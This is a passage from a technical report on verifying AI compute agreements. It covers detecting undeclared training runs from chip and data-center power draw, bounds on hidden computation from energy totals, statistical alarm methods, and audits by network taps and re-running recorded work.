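A disguise that slows training also gives the verifier more time to find the run. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest disguise slowed the smallest model's training by 69%, so a 30-day run would take 98 days on the same chips. The disguise would make this run easier to find, because the verifier would need only 22 random audits even with a 48% detection rate, compared with 35 for the undisguised run with a perfect check. For the largest model, the slowdown was 34% and the verifier would need 49 audits.

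An operator could add chips to finish on time, but the run would still use more chip-days, which makes it easier to find by sampling single chips. The disguise also restricts which weights the training can change, so it may suit adjusting an existing model better than training a large one from scratch.

### Testing a chip through an untrusted computer

A verifier may have neither its own probe nor trustworthy readings from the chip. Monfared and colleagues designed their timed puzzles for this case, in which the operator may have tampered with both the chip and its host computer. Each puzzle loads a different part of the chip, so a slow answer to one indicates that the part it loads is busy.

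The most distinctive puzzle tests the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of the memory with random data and then, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that depends on that data. In a test with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host computer's memory. A language model with 72 billion weights left too little room for the data, and this was detectable from the delay.

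The memory test takes up memory that the operator could otherwise use for permitted work. The other puzzles need less memory, but they run continuously, draw extra power and slow permitted work. Monfared and colleagues tested all of them alongside inference, not training, and did not calculate error rates. The experiments therefore don't provide the probability of detecting training in a single window, which an audit formula would need. The puzzles might still expose a busy chip that the operator has declared idle.

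### What total energy can and cannot show

Another approach is to ignore the pattern of the readings and add up the energy. Every calculation uses some energy, so a total that is too high for the declared work would suggest hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison could miss. They express the answer as a fraction, β:

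β = (most hidden operations that the energy total cannot rule out) / (operations the chip could perform in the same period at full speed)

Full speed in this formula means the chip's full speed in the number format of the declared work. A β of 0 means the total leaves no room for hidden work, and a β of 1 means the hidden work could equal everything the chip can do at that speed in the period. Values above 1 are possible because hidden work could use a simpler number format, in which the chip performs more operations per second.

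The uncertainty arises because the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Let D be the number of declared operations, and let r<sub>hi</sub> and r<sub>lo</sub> be the most and least energy that each might use. Let ΔE be the uncertainty about energy spent on anything other than calculation, and c the least energy that a hidden operation might use. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so:

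Hidden operations ≤ ((r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>) × D + ΔE) / c

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β uses whichever of the two limits is lower.

On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation in a 16-bit format, and as little as 0.51 per hidden operation in an 8-bit format. Each declared operation can therefore leave 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for about two hidden operations. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the remaining 58% of the time can fit hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

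This β of 1.16 is an upper limit, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favors the operator at once. The researchers also ran pairs of real jobs with equal energy totals, in which one job did only the declared work and the other also did hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, while the declared work used only about 22%. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

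Knowing more about the work lowers the limit. A large training run would probably use a 16-bit format, which reduces β to 0.66. If the verifier instead re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, β falls to 0.34, even for hidden 8-bit work. It falls to 0.059 if the chip was also already warm and the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the measured language-model layers. But a re-run is a fair comparison only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no deployable method can establish the clock speed.

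Even the lowest figure could allow a large hidden run. If it applied to a site with a million A100s, the hidden work could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. This is only a rough illustration, since the calculation covers just one chip. Measuring for longer would not help much, because it averages out random meter errors but does not reveal how much energy each operation used.

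Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic about energy. They argue that training on a given amount of text must use about three times as much energy as inference on it, so an operator cannot remove the difference without giving up the training. But the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed, and the operator can vary both the amount of text and the energy per operation. The verifier also can't tell from total energy what kind of work the chip did, so this measurement can supplement a classifier but not replace one.

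### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder. A language model writes many answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the chips then adjust the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers can take up much of the computation, and it is physically the same work as answering users. A classifier can therefore correctly label a window of this work as inference without detecting that it was part of a training run.

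None of the experiments above included reinforcement learning. The inference recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp contained only prefill, so they did not show how the forest would classify a model generating an answer. All of their training windows contained a complete optimizer update. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* counts a window as training only if it contains a full step, and leaves windows with only part of a step out of its detection rates. In reinforcement learning, many windows could fall between two updates.

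The effect on audits depends on how the operator arranges the work. If four-fifths of the chips generate answers and one-fifth update the weights, a verifier who examines one random chip at a time could recognize at most 20% of the windows from the run. For a run that occupied the whole site for 30 days, the verifier would need 181 random audits instead of 35 to have a 95% chance of detection. Longer windows would not help, because the chips that generate answers never update the weights.

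If the same chips alternate between the two tasks, a window of several minutes may contain both, and a test for a single update could detect the training. In the closest measured case, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing it with a larger amount of inference. The forest still detected 87.3% of the training when this family of disguises was left out of the example data. This evidence is only indirect, because reinforcement learning could produce different readings.

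The rule must also specify whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts towards a compute limit. If it does, the verifier must distinguish answers generated for training from those generated for users. Power readings may not be enough to do that, so the verifier would probably need records of where the answers went.

### One server and a whole site

The experiments so far leave out much of what a large data center does. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion weights on at most eight chips in one server. They did not test training across several servers, inference for many simultaneous users, or chips from companies other than Nvidia. They also note that an operator who wrote low-level chip software might find disguises they did not try.

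False alarms matter more when a run occupies only a small share of the chips. In the earlier example, a verifier needed 377 one-chip samples for a 95% chance of finding a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a stock of a million chips. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, those samples would contain about three correctly flagged windows and 12 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate could also be very different at a real site, because it depends on the mix of permitted work. A data center that processed many long prompts might have a rate far above the 3.06% measured in the experiments, since prefill can look like training.

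Gargiulo and Kulp placed their probe on the supply of a single chip, as did *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A meter on a rack or a building would record the combined draw of many chips, cooling and other equipment. Neither experiment tested whether the dip from an optimizer update would still be visible in that total.

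## From single windows to a whole run

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the combined power draw of a whole data center, which the experiments on single chips and servers could not measure. In the simulation, five minutes of readings are usually enough to recognize training if the operator does not hide it. But over a year, even a low false-alarm rate produces hundreds of false alarms, and a disguise that works in one window tends to work in the next. They therefore also tested how well a verifier can judge a whole day of windows together.

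### The simulated data center

One large job uses 90% of the AI work's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. The verifier has to tell from the total power whether the large job is training or inference. The small jobs run in both cases, so the verifier has to ignore their faint training rhythms.

The model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which used it to study how AI data centers disturb the grid. In their model, each training step lasts about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of that time, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues made the step length drift over time, because in a real run one overheated chip or congested link can slow every step for seconds to hours.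 They also wrote their own model of inference, since Ko and Zhu did not provide one.

### How the tracker works

A simple test checks for a peak at one fixed frequency across the whole window. In the simulation, it caught 98% of training windows when the rhythm held steady, 59% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 cycles a second, and 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4. Detection falls because the wandering spreads the peak over many frequencies.

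Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, which follows the peak as it moves. Engineers developed the method for passive sonar, and astronomers later adopted it to search for gravitational waves. It has five steps:

1. The software cuts the five-minute window into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting eight seconds after the one before.
2. It breaks down the power in each frame by frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 of a cycle per second apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
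3. It divides the power in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, the bin's contrast, is 0 for a typical bin and 3 for a bin with about 20 times the typical power.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. The path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
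5. It divides the best path's total by 36 and flags the window if this score is above a threshold.

In one line, the score is:

V = (1/36) × max(sum of contrasts − number of bins moved)

Suppose the training peak moves up one bin, so that the new bin has a contrast of 3 and the old one falls to 0.5. Following the peak scores 3 − 1 = 2 points in that frame, while staying put scores 0.5, so the best path follows a peak that drifts slowly. Inference also produces bright bins, but at unrelated frequencies in successive frames, and a path that jumped between them would lose more points than it gained.

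There are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, far too many to check one by one, so the software moves from frame to frame and keeps only the best path into each bin. It can discard the others because any continuation of a worse path would score higher if it started from the better one.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1% of simulated inference windows exceed. At that threshold, the tracker flagged every training window when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5, the largest drift in the simulation. A benchmark test that used the exact average spectrum of each kind of load caught every training window. The readings therefore contained enough information to detect them all, and the tracker's few misses come from its method.

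### What the meter must record

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. The table shows what happens outside these limits.

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | none | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | none | 33% |

Averaging over a full second removes the signal because each average covers about one whole training step, both its high and low parts. The minimum of two readings a second applies to a meter that lets fast changes through. A meter that filters them out before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the tracker's range.

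Existing grid instruments are fast enough. The phasor measurement units on power grids commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla's *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) rates them highly effective for slow oscillations. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings that these units recorded at a substation serving a data center in the territory of Dominion Energy, a US utility. The swings first looked like a grid fault, but longer records pointed to the load itself. Cheerla reports that the load was cycling about 0.4 times a second. That rate is within the tracker's range, although nobody has published a test of the tracker on those records.

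The verifier also has to meter every source of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, warns that an operator can generate electricity off the grid, where a utility's meter would miss it.

### Why one flagged window proves little

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a year's 105,120 windows would produce about 1,050 false flags at a site that never hosted a large training run. An undisguised 30-day run would add about 8,300 true flags, which would be hard to overlook in the full record. A single flagged window, drawn at random, is much weaker evidence. If a verifier thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a hidden 30-day run, the flag raises that chance to about 49%. For a run with the most effective disguise in the simulation, the flag raises it to only 26%.

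A stricter threshold would reduce false flags. But to keep the chance of even one false flag in a year at 5%, the check could flag only about one in two million windows that contain no undeclared training. The verifier would need millions of windows known to be free of undeclared training to find that threshold, and many windows from a disguised run would probably fall below it.

### Combining evidence over time

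Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead of judging each one separately. They first rank each window against 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run. If k of these score at least as high as the new window, its p-value is (k + 1)/5,001, so a low p-value means an unusually strong rhythm. They then convert the p-value, p, into an evidence score, e:

e = 1/(2√p)

A window with a p-value of 0.25 has a score of 1 and counts as neutral. One at the 1% level scores 5, and the least suspicious window possible scores 0.5. The verifier multiplies the scores together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Here is an example with five windows:

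| Window | p-value | Evidence score | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 25 | 221 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 12.5 | 2,762 |

The alarm comes after the fifth window, or 25 minutes. Window 2 would not have been flagged at the 1% level, but it still adds to the evidence. Window 3 looks like ordinary inference and reduces that evidence.

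The threshold of 1,000 limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. If a site does only permitted work that resembles the reference windows, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average evidence score is:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> 1/(2√p) dp = 1

The product therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, since a higher chance would make the game pay out more than $1 on average. The general rule, Ville's inequality, is that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is at most α (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). Other formulas for e also have this property. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the family e = κp<sup>κ−1</sup>, where κ is any number between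 0 and 1, and Kimpson and colleagues use κ = 1/2.

In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%), which is consistent with the intended 0.1%. A simpler method counts the flagged windows and raises an alarm if there are too many for an innocent site. It also had a low false-alarm rate, but it caught fewer disguised runs, and the verifier must decide in advance when to count. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a verifier using the running product can lower the alarm threshold by committing to an end date, but may lose the guarantee on the false-alarm rate by watching past that date.

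A verifier who watched for a year would have to restart the product regularly. Although the average score of an honest window is 1, a few very high scores account for much of that average, so the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window. After 100 days of honest work, it would be so small that it would take even a blatant training run more than five days to raise it to 1,000. Restarting the product at 1 every day prevents this, but it also creates 365 chances a year for a false alarm. With a daily alarm threshold of 7,300 instead of 1,000, the chance of any false alarm in a year is at most 5%.

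### Disguised runs over a day

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. In two of the three exceptions, the disguise hid no more than 24% of windows and made training take at least 2.6 times as long. The third, which makes the amount of work in each training step highly irregular, hid 55% of windows without slowing the chips, and a variant of it hid 73%.

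The researchers then simulated 200 day-long runs with each version and applied the running product to the consecutive windows.

| | First version | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs flagged within 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs flagged within 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs flagged within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute in small-scale training | 267% | 93% |

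The first version failed within three hours in 95% of runs. The variant hides more and costs less, so an operator would have little reason to choose the first version.

The extra compute is needed because a model learns less from the same text when the steps are so uneven. To measure this, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) and repeated each test three times. When they adjusted the training settings to suit the variant, the extra compute fell only from 93% to 81%. With 93% more compute, a 30-day run would take 58 days on the same chips. The extra compute may be higher or lower for a frontier model, since it depends on how large the steps are compared with the largest size at which that model still learns efficiently.

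### Correlated misses

The variant escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the running product had no tendency to grow, so the test would not flag them however long the verifier watched. More windows therefore cannot raise the detection rate above 87.5%. This ceiling is uncertain because it is estimated from only 200 runs, and its 95% interval is about 82% to 91%.

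The formula for independent draws has no such ceiling. It uses only the average window detection rate, here 27%, even though the rate may differ greatly between runs. If every window of every run had a 27% chance of being flagged, ten windows from a run would give a 96% chance of at least one flag. If the check instead flagged every window in 27% of runs and none in the others, the chance would stay at 27% no matter how many windows were sampled.

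The simulated runs fall between these extremes. Each run's rhythm and the smaller jobs around it stayed the same all day, so a run that was hard to recognize in the morning was still hard to recognize at night. In 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker flagged 2% of windows or fewer, hardly more than the 1% it flags when no large run is taking place. For the average rate, the independent formula gives 134 random audits a year. With that many audits, a 30-day run with a rate of 2% has only about a 20% chance of producing a true flag, while a year without a large run has a 74% chance of producing at least one false flag.

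Auditing longer windows does not remove the problem. When each day is treated as a single window, the running product catches 87% of disguised runs. The next table uses these day-long windows to compare two assumptions about a 30-day run. In the middle column, each audited training day has an independent 87% chance of exposing the run. In the last column, one run in eight can never be caught, and each audited training day from any other run has a 99.4% chance of exposing it, so the average is still 87%.

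| Random day-long audits in a year | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if one run in eight is always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 59% | 56% |
| 35 | 93% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87.5% |
| 365 | over 99.9% | 87.5% |

With a dozen audits, the assumptions hardly matter, because most misses come from audits that land outside the run. They matter much more when a verifier relies on many audits to reach a high target. Repeating the same check does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats many checks at once.

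The 87.5% ceiling may be too optimistic, because Kimpson and colleagues drew each run's rhythm at random from the range in the model, and the disguise worked well only in part of that range. They assume that the operator knows how the detector works, so an operator might be able to choose a rhythm from that part and raise its chance of escaping well above one in eight. The ceiling would then also be a poor guide to deterrence. An 87.5% chance of detection is enough to deter an operator who would lose the model and pay a penalty of more than a seventh of its value, but only if the operator cannot tell in advance that its run will escape.

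A real run lasts for weeks, and restarts or changes to its settings might make it detectable on some days. A better test could also recover some of the missed windows. Kimpson and colleagues tried one that adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. It raised the window detection rate for the variant from 28% to 36%, but still missed most of the windows. A check that fails for different reasons, such as one based on network traffic, might catch runs that the power meter misses.

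### Continuous watching and occasional audits

A year of power readings is small enough to analyze in full, so a verifier with a trusted meter gains little by examining only a sample. Continuous monitoring also detects a run much faster. Each flagged window multiplies the running product by at least 5, so five in a row always bring it past 1,000, and an undisguised run would usually trigger the alarm within half an hour. With random live audits and a perfect check, the verifier would need nearly 1,100 audits a year for a 95% chance of catching a run within a day. When every window counts, the operator also can't avoid detection by pausing the run during audits.

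The running product works less well on windows drawn at random from the whole year, because only about one audit in twelve lands in a 30-day run and the windows outside the run lower the product. Even if every training window scored higher than all 5,000 reference windows, the product would typically need about 60 random audits to reach 1,000. A check that classified every window correctly would need 35 audits for a 95% chance of finding the run.

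If an agreement lets the verifier open only a few windows, the verifier can combine the two methods. It could do 35 random audits a year and, after any flag, open the following day's windows and start a new product there. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 35 audits produce an average of 0.35 false flags a year. Each false flag has at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm in the follow-up, so the yearly chance is at most about 0.04%. The operator would usually have to open less than three hours of records. This plan works well for an undisguised run, but a disguised one might never produce the first flag.

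### Simulated data and slower rhythms

No one has yet confirmed these detection rates at a real facility. Ko and Zhu took their settings from published measurements and found that the simulated power looked similar to public recordings, but they could not make a precise comparison because data-center operators keep their measurements private. An attendee at a webinar by NASPI (2026), a group that promotes grid measurement, said that very few public recordings come from actual facilities. The inference model has weaker support than the training model because Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software works and have not checked it against measurements. They plan a test with many chips and an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

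Real runs may also have slower rhythms than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives one to ten seconds as a representative range for a training step on H100 chips. The tracker searches only for rhythms of at least 0.3 cycles a second, which excludes the main rhythm of a run whose steps last longer than 3.3 seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a power recording in which the largest dips come about every 22 seconds, which is longer than one of the tracker's frames. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but nobody has reported how well this would work.

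Asynchronous training may have no steady rhythm, because the chips do not wait for one another at every step. To represent this, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run with a drifting, slipping rhythm and tested three classifiers that used more features of the power draw than the tracker's score. The classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of the run's windows. Even the best result is weak evidence, because the test left out the smaller jobs that would share the meter in a real data center. The study also did not simulate reinforcement learning.

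### Batteries that smooth the load

Energy storage could hide the rhythm from the meter without slowing training. A battery that supplied power during each calculation phase and recharged during each exchange would flatten the load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate complete smoothing. When they halved the swing near the training rhythm, detection fell by at most two percentage points, but reducing the swing by 90% or more near the middle of the range lowered detection to between 45% and 63%.

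Operators have legitimate reasons to install such equipment, because large power swings can damage generators and other parts of the grid. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that spreads sudden changes in a rack's power draw over 30 seconds or more. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) proposes large battery installations for the same purpose. Utilities are also starting to limit power swings. Fuller (2026) explains in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* that Southern Company, a US utility, restricts regular swings between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a band that contains the tracker's whole search range.

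A limit on swings does not necessarily remove the signal completely. Cheerla puts Southern Company's limit at 10 megawatts in this band, which would still allow a 1% swing at a site drawing 1,000 megawatts. It is unknown whether the tracker could find such a weak rhythm. A safer solution is to place the meter between the battery and the chips, where the battery has not yet smoothed the load. The verifier could also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the battery is inside the rack, the meter has to go there too, and the verifier loses the convenience of a single meter outside the building.

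### Permitted work that looks like training

The running product protects an honest operator against random false flags, but not against flags caused by permitted work with a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a repetitive non-AI program and the cycling of a chip's own power controller. Their three classifiers labeled at least 97% of the windows from each load as training. Running such a load for half an hour could trigger the alarm, and longer monitoring would make the evidence of training look stronger.

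The guarantee assumes that the windows' p-values are independent and that the reference windows resemble the site's permitted work. A background job that ran for weeks could break both assumptions and cause correlated false flags. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using the facility's own records to set the threshold, but the verifier would first need to establish that those records contain no prohibited training.

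Astronomers face a similar problem when equipment produces signals that resemble gravitational waves, and they keep lists of the frequencies to ignore. A verifier could make such a list for each data center, but would need access to the hardware. An operator who knew the list could also run prohibited training at one of the ignored frequencies.

Even a perfect meter could not distinguish training from a program that carried out every training step and then discarded the result, because both would draw exactly the same power. The tracker also cannot separate a prohibited run from permitted training below a compute threshold. The meter's energy total might help to judge the size of a run, but Kimpson and colleagues found in their work on hidden computation that it sets only a loose limit on that size. An alarm from the power meter is therefore a reason to ask the operator for more detailed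 records of the flagged hours, but is not enough to establish a violation.

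## Sampling network traffic and re-running recorded work

Network records can help identify which program triggered a power-meter alarm, because they contain the data that entered and left a group of chips. The verifier can then re-run a random sample of the recorded work on trusted machines and check whether the results match.

So far, this approach rests mostly on design studies. Cankaya estimated the cost of network taps from product data sheets and published descriptions of data centers, and Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Neither study included a trial at a working data center. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean and the engineering company Amodo Design have built physical prototypes of the taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested limits on communication, using four chips.

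### Where a tap can sit

The simplest tap is a glass splitter that diverts 5% to 10% of the light in an optical fiber to a recording device and lets the rest continue. The splitter contains no electronics and adds no delay. Copper wires, which connect chips over a few meters, need a more complex device that reads the signal and sends it on. Cankaya expects such a device to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

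The table gives Cankaya's estimates of what taps would cost as a share of the cost of the data center.

| Links with taps | What they carry | What the taps record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Prompts, answers, instructions | All traffic | under 0.01% |
| To storage | Datasets, model weights, checkpoints | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Between chips (optical links only) | Results exchanged during training | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% |

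The outside links are cheap to tap because they carry little traffic relative to the site's size. For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya allowed for 60 terabits a second, 100 times the estimated traffic from serving users. Recording it would take about 150 processors and 300 optical transceivers, at a total cost of $885,000. A comparable data center, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion. But Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic at such a site as an open question, and the estimate would be too low if other traffic is much heavier than assumed.

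A block of 256 chips can exchange about 205 terabits a second with other blocks, far too much to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each of these links and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The equipment to capture 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the block's $12 million value.

That price does not include storage. At 0.01%, the recorder would capture about 220 terabytes a day from each block. It could keep only hashes, but the operator would then have to reproduce the captured data exactly during an audit. A sparser sample may work better. Saving one exchange an hour would still yield 720 samples from a 30-day run, and Cankaya argues that a single sample is distinctive enough to check against the declared work.

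Inside a block, taps are harder to install. A splitter weakens the signal, and many of the short optical links have little signal to spare. Nvidia also sells systems that connect 72 chips by copper, and it plans larger ones. Optical taps would miss all traffic that stays within such a system. Baker and colleagues conclude that recording all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some hardware. They suggest that taps farther from the chips might support re-running but could not replace it.

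The best place for the taps also depends on the work. A block of a few hundred chips can serve a language model on its own, so taps around the block would record all of its prompts and answers. This could help with reinforcement learning, where a power meter cannot distinguish answers for users from answers for training. Answers for training would have to leave the block to reach the chips that update the weights, so the taps would record them. A large training run spans many blocks, so the verifier must either tap the fast links between them or treat the whole cluster as one unit.

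Encryption could make the recorded traffic useless. Cankaya notes that most AI clusters do not encrypt their internal traffic and that operators can usually keep the keys for an audit. Nvidia is moving towards hardware that hides the keys even from the operator, which would remove this option.

### The audit step by step

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, sets out a complete audit procedure:

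1. The tap computes a hash for each group of data packets that passes and sends it to both sides, without interpreting the contents.
2. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
3. The operator stores the contents and writes a manifest, which lists the piece of work that each range of hashes belongs to.
4. The verifier, who already holds the hashes, draws some of them at random.
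5. The operator loads the matching contents into an isolated group of machines inside the data center, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
6. These machines check the contents against the hashes, re-run the work and compare the result with the recorded one.
7. The machines release a verdict to both sides, and the contents stay inside.

At least three separate systems, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party, do the checking and release a verdict only if they agree, so the procedure does not need a computer that both sides trust. Within each system, the fast chips that repeat the calculation receive only its inputs. A simpler device holds the recorded result and compares it with the chips' output, so a compromised chip cannot pass the test by copying the recorded result.

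If the contents are missing or do not match the hash, the operator fails the audit. If the contents match but the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false manifest or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three systems disagree.

### Why the operator must commit first

Suppose a record has a million segments, each a short piece of work that the verifier can re-run separately, and the manifest is false for 10,000 of them. The verifier re-runs a sample of 300. An operator that must hand over the hashes before learning the sample has to prepare convincing forgeries for all 10,000 false segments, whereas one that learned the sample first would need to forge only the three or so false segments in it. The sample must also be unpredictable, or the operator would make sure that none of its 300 segments was false.

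A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the operator handed it over, but an operator who writes its own log can commit to a false one. Taps make this harder because they compute the hashes from the traffic, so any false explanation has to fit data that crossed the network. The verifier can also recheck old hashes later with better software, and the operator cannot know in advance what that software will detect.

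### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction x of the committed segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − x)<sup>k</sup>

This is the formula for random audits, with x in place of L/N. It assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. For a 95% chance of detection, k must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − x):

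- If x is 1%, k = −2.996/−0.01005 = 298.1, so the verifier re-runs 299 segments.
- If x is 0.1%, k = −2.996/−0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the verifier re-runs 2,995 segments.

Cankaya rounds these numbers to 300 and 3,000. As with random audits of time windows, the size of the record hardly affects them.

For a site with a million chips, 1% of a year's work is 3.65 million chip-days, slightly more than the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in the earlier example would need. The verifier could therefore expect 299 re-runs to expose a run of about that size that the operator had recorded as something else, provided that each segment covers the same amount of chip time. A tenth of a percent of the year's work is 365,000 chip-days, less than half of what Llama 3 used.

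The computation needed to re-run a segment depends on the segment's length. Serving one user's request is a small calculation. For declared training, Baker and colleagues propose re-running the work between two neighboring checkpoints, which could involve every chip in the run. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips and the trusted cluster has 1,000 of the same type. If checkpoints are an hour apart, each re-run takes 100 hours, and 299 re-runs take more than three years. If they are a minute apart, 299 re-runs take about three weeks, but the operator has to save a very large file every minute.

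Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, might one day replace the trusted machines. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 299 proofs would take about 67 chip-hours and 2,995 would take about 28 chip-days. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of the original calculation.

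### False records that mostly reproduce

The formula can mislead if most of a false record is genuine. Baker and colleagues discuss training records that join pieces of different runs. Each piece reproduces correctly, and only the joins are false. If one of 10,000 segments contains a join, re-running 299 segments at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend re-running a sample of segments and also applying tests that need little compute to every segment. These tests include a check for sudden jumps in the weights and the transcript checks by Choi and colleagues described earlier. The verifier could also inspect the code and data for signs that someone designed them to pass the audit. Baker and colleagues describe the existing experiments on these tests as limited.

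### Cheating or numerical noise

A re-run can differ from the original even when the operator is honest. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, with rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations, and their order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together.

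Even rare mismatches of this kind could make an honest record look false in a large audit. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to reproduce, 2,995 re-runs of a fully honest record would have a 95% chance of producing at least one mismatch. The chance would be the same if 0.1% of the record were false and every honest segment reproduced. If only one honest segment in 100,000 failed to reproduce, the chance of a mismatch in a fully honest record would fall to 3%.

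Accepting approximate matches avoids these false alarms but lets operators hide work within the tolerance. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, argues that re-running should leave less than 0.01% of a server's output unexplained. The prototypes it considers leave about 1%.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tolerance. It found that two widely used programs for running language models produce identical results if the re-run follows the same order of operations. The operator does not have to use slower settings, but it must record details such as the software version and the number of requests in each batch, and avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

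The re-run does not need the same chip. In the study, software developed by Cankaya reproduced the results of several Nvidia chip models, so the verifier could use a machine from a supplier it trusts. Cankaya calls the software a proof of concept and has not yet made it efficient.

If re-runs were exact, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence of a false record, though hardware faults and errors in the recorded settings could still cause mismatches. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure how often such faults occur and agree in advance on how to investigate them. The study also covers only inference. For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record.

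### Classifying work and limiting communication

Scher and Thiergart would re-run part of the declared work in a data center that all sides trust. They consider this hard to achieve, so they look for ways to rule out training without repeating the calculation.

A verifier could classify the work from measurements such as power draw. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would withstand a determined government, but think it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labeled examples from the site itself. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement. It may separate training from inference, but it cannot show which model the chips ran or what data they used.

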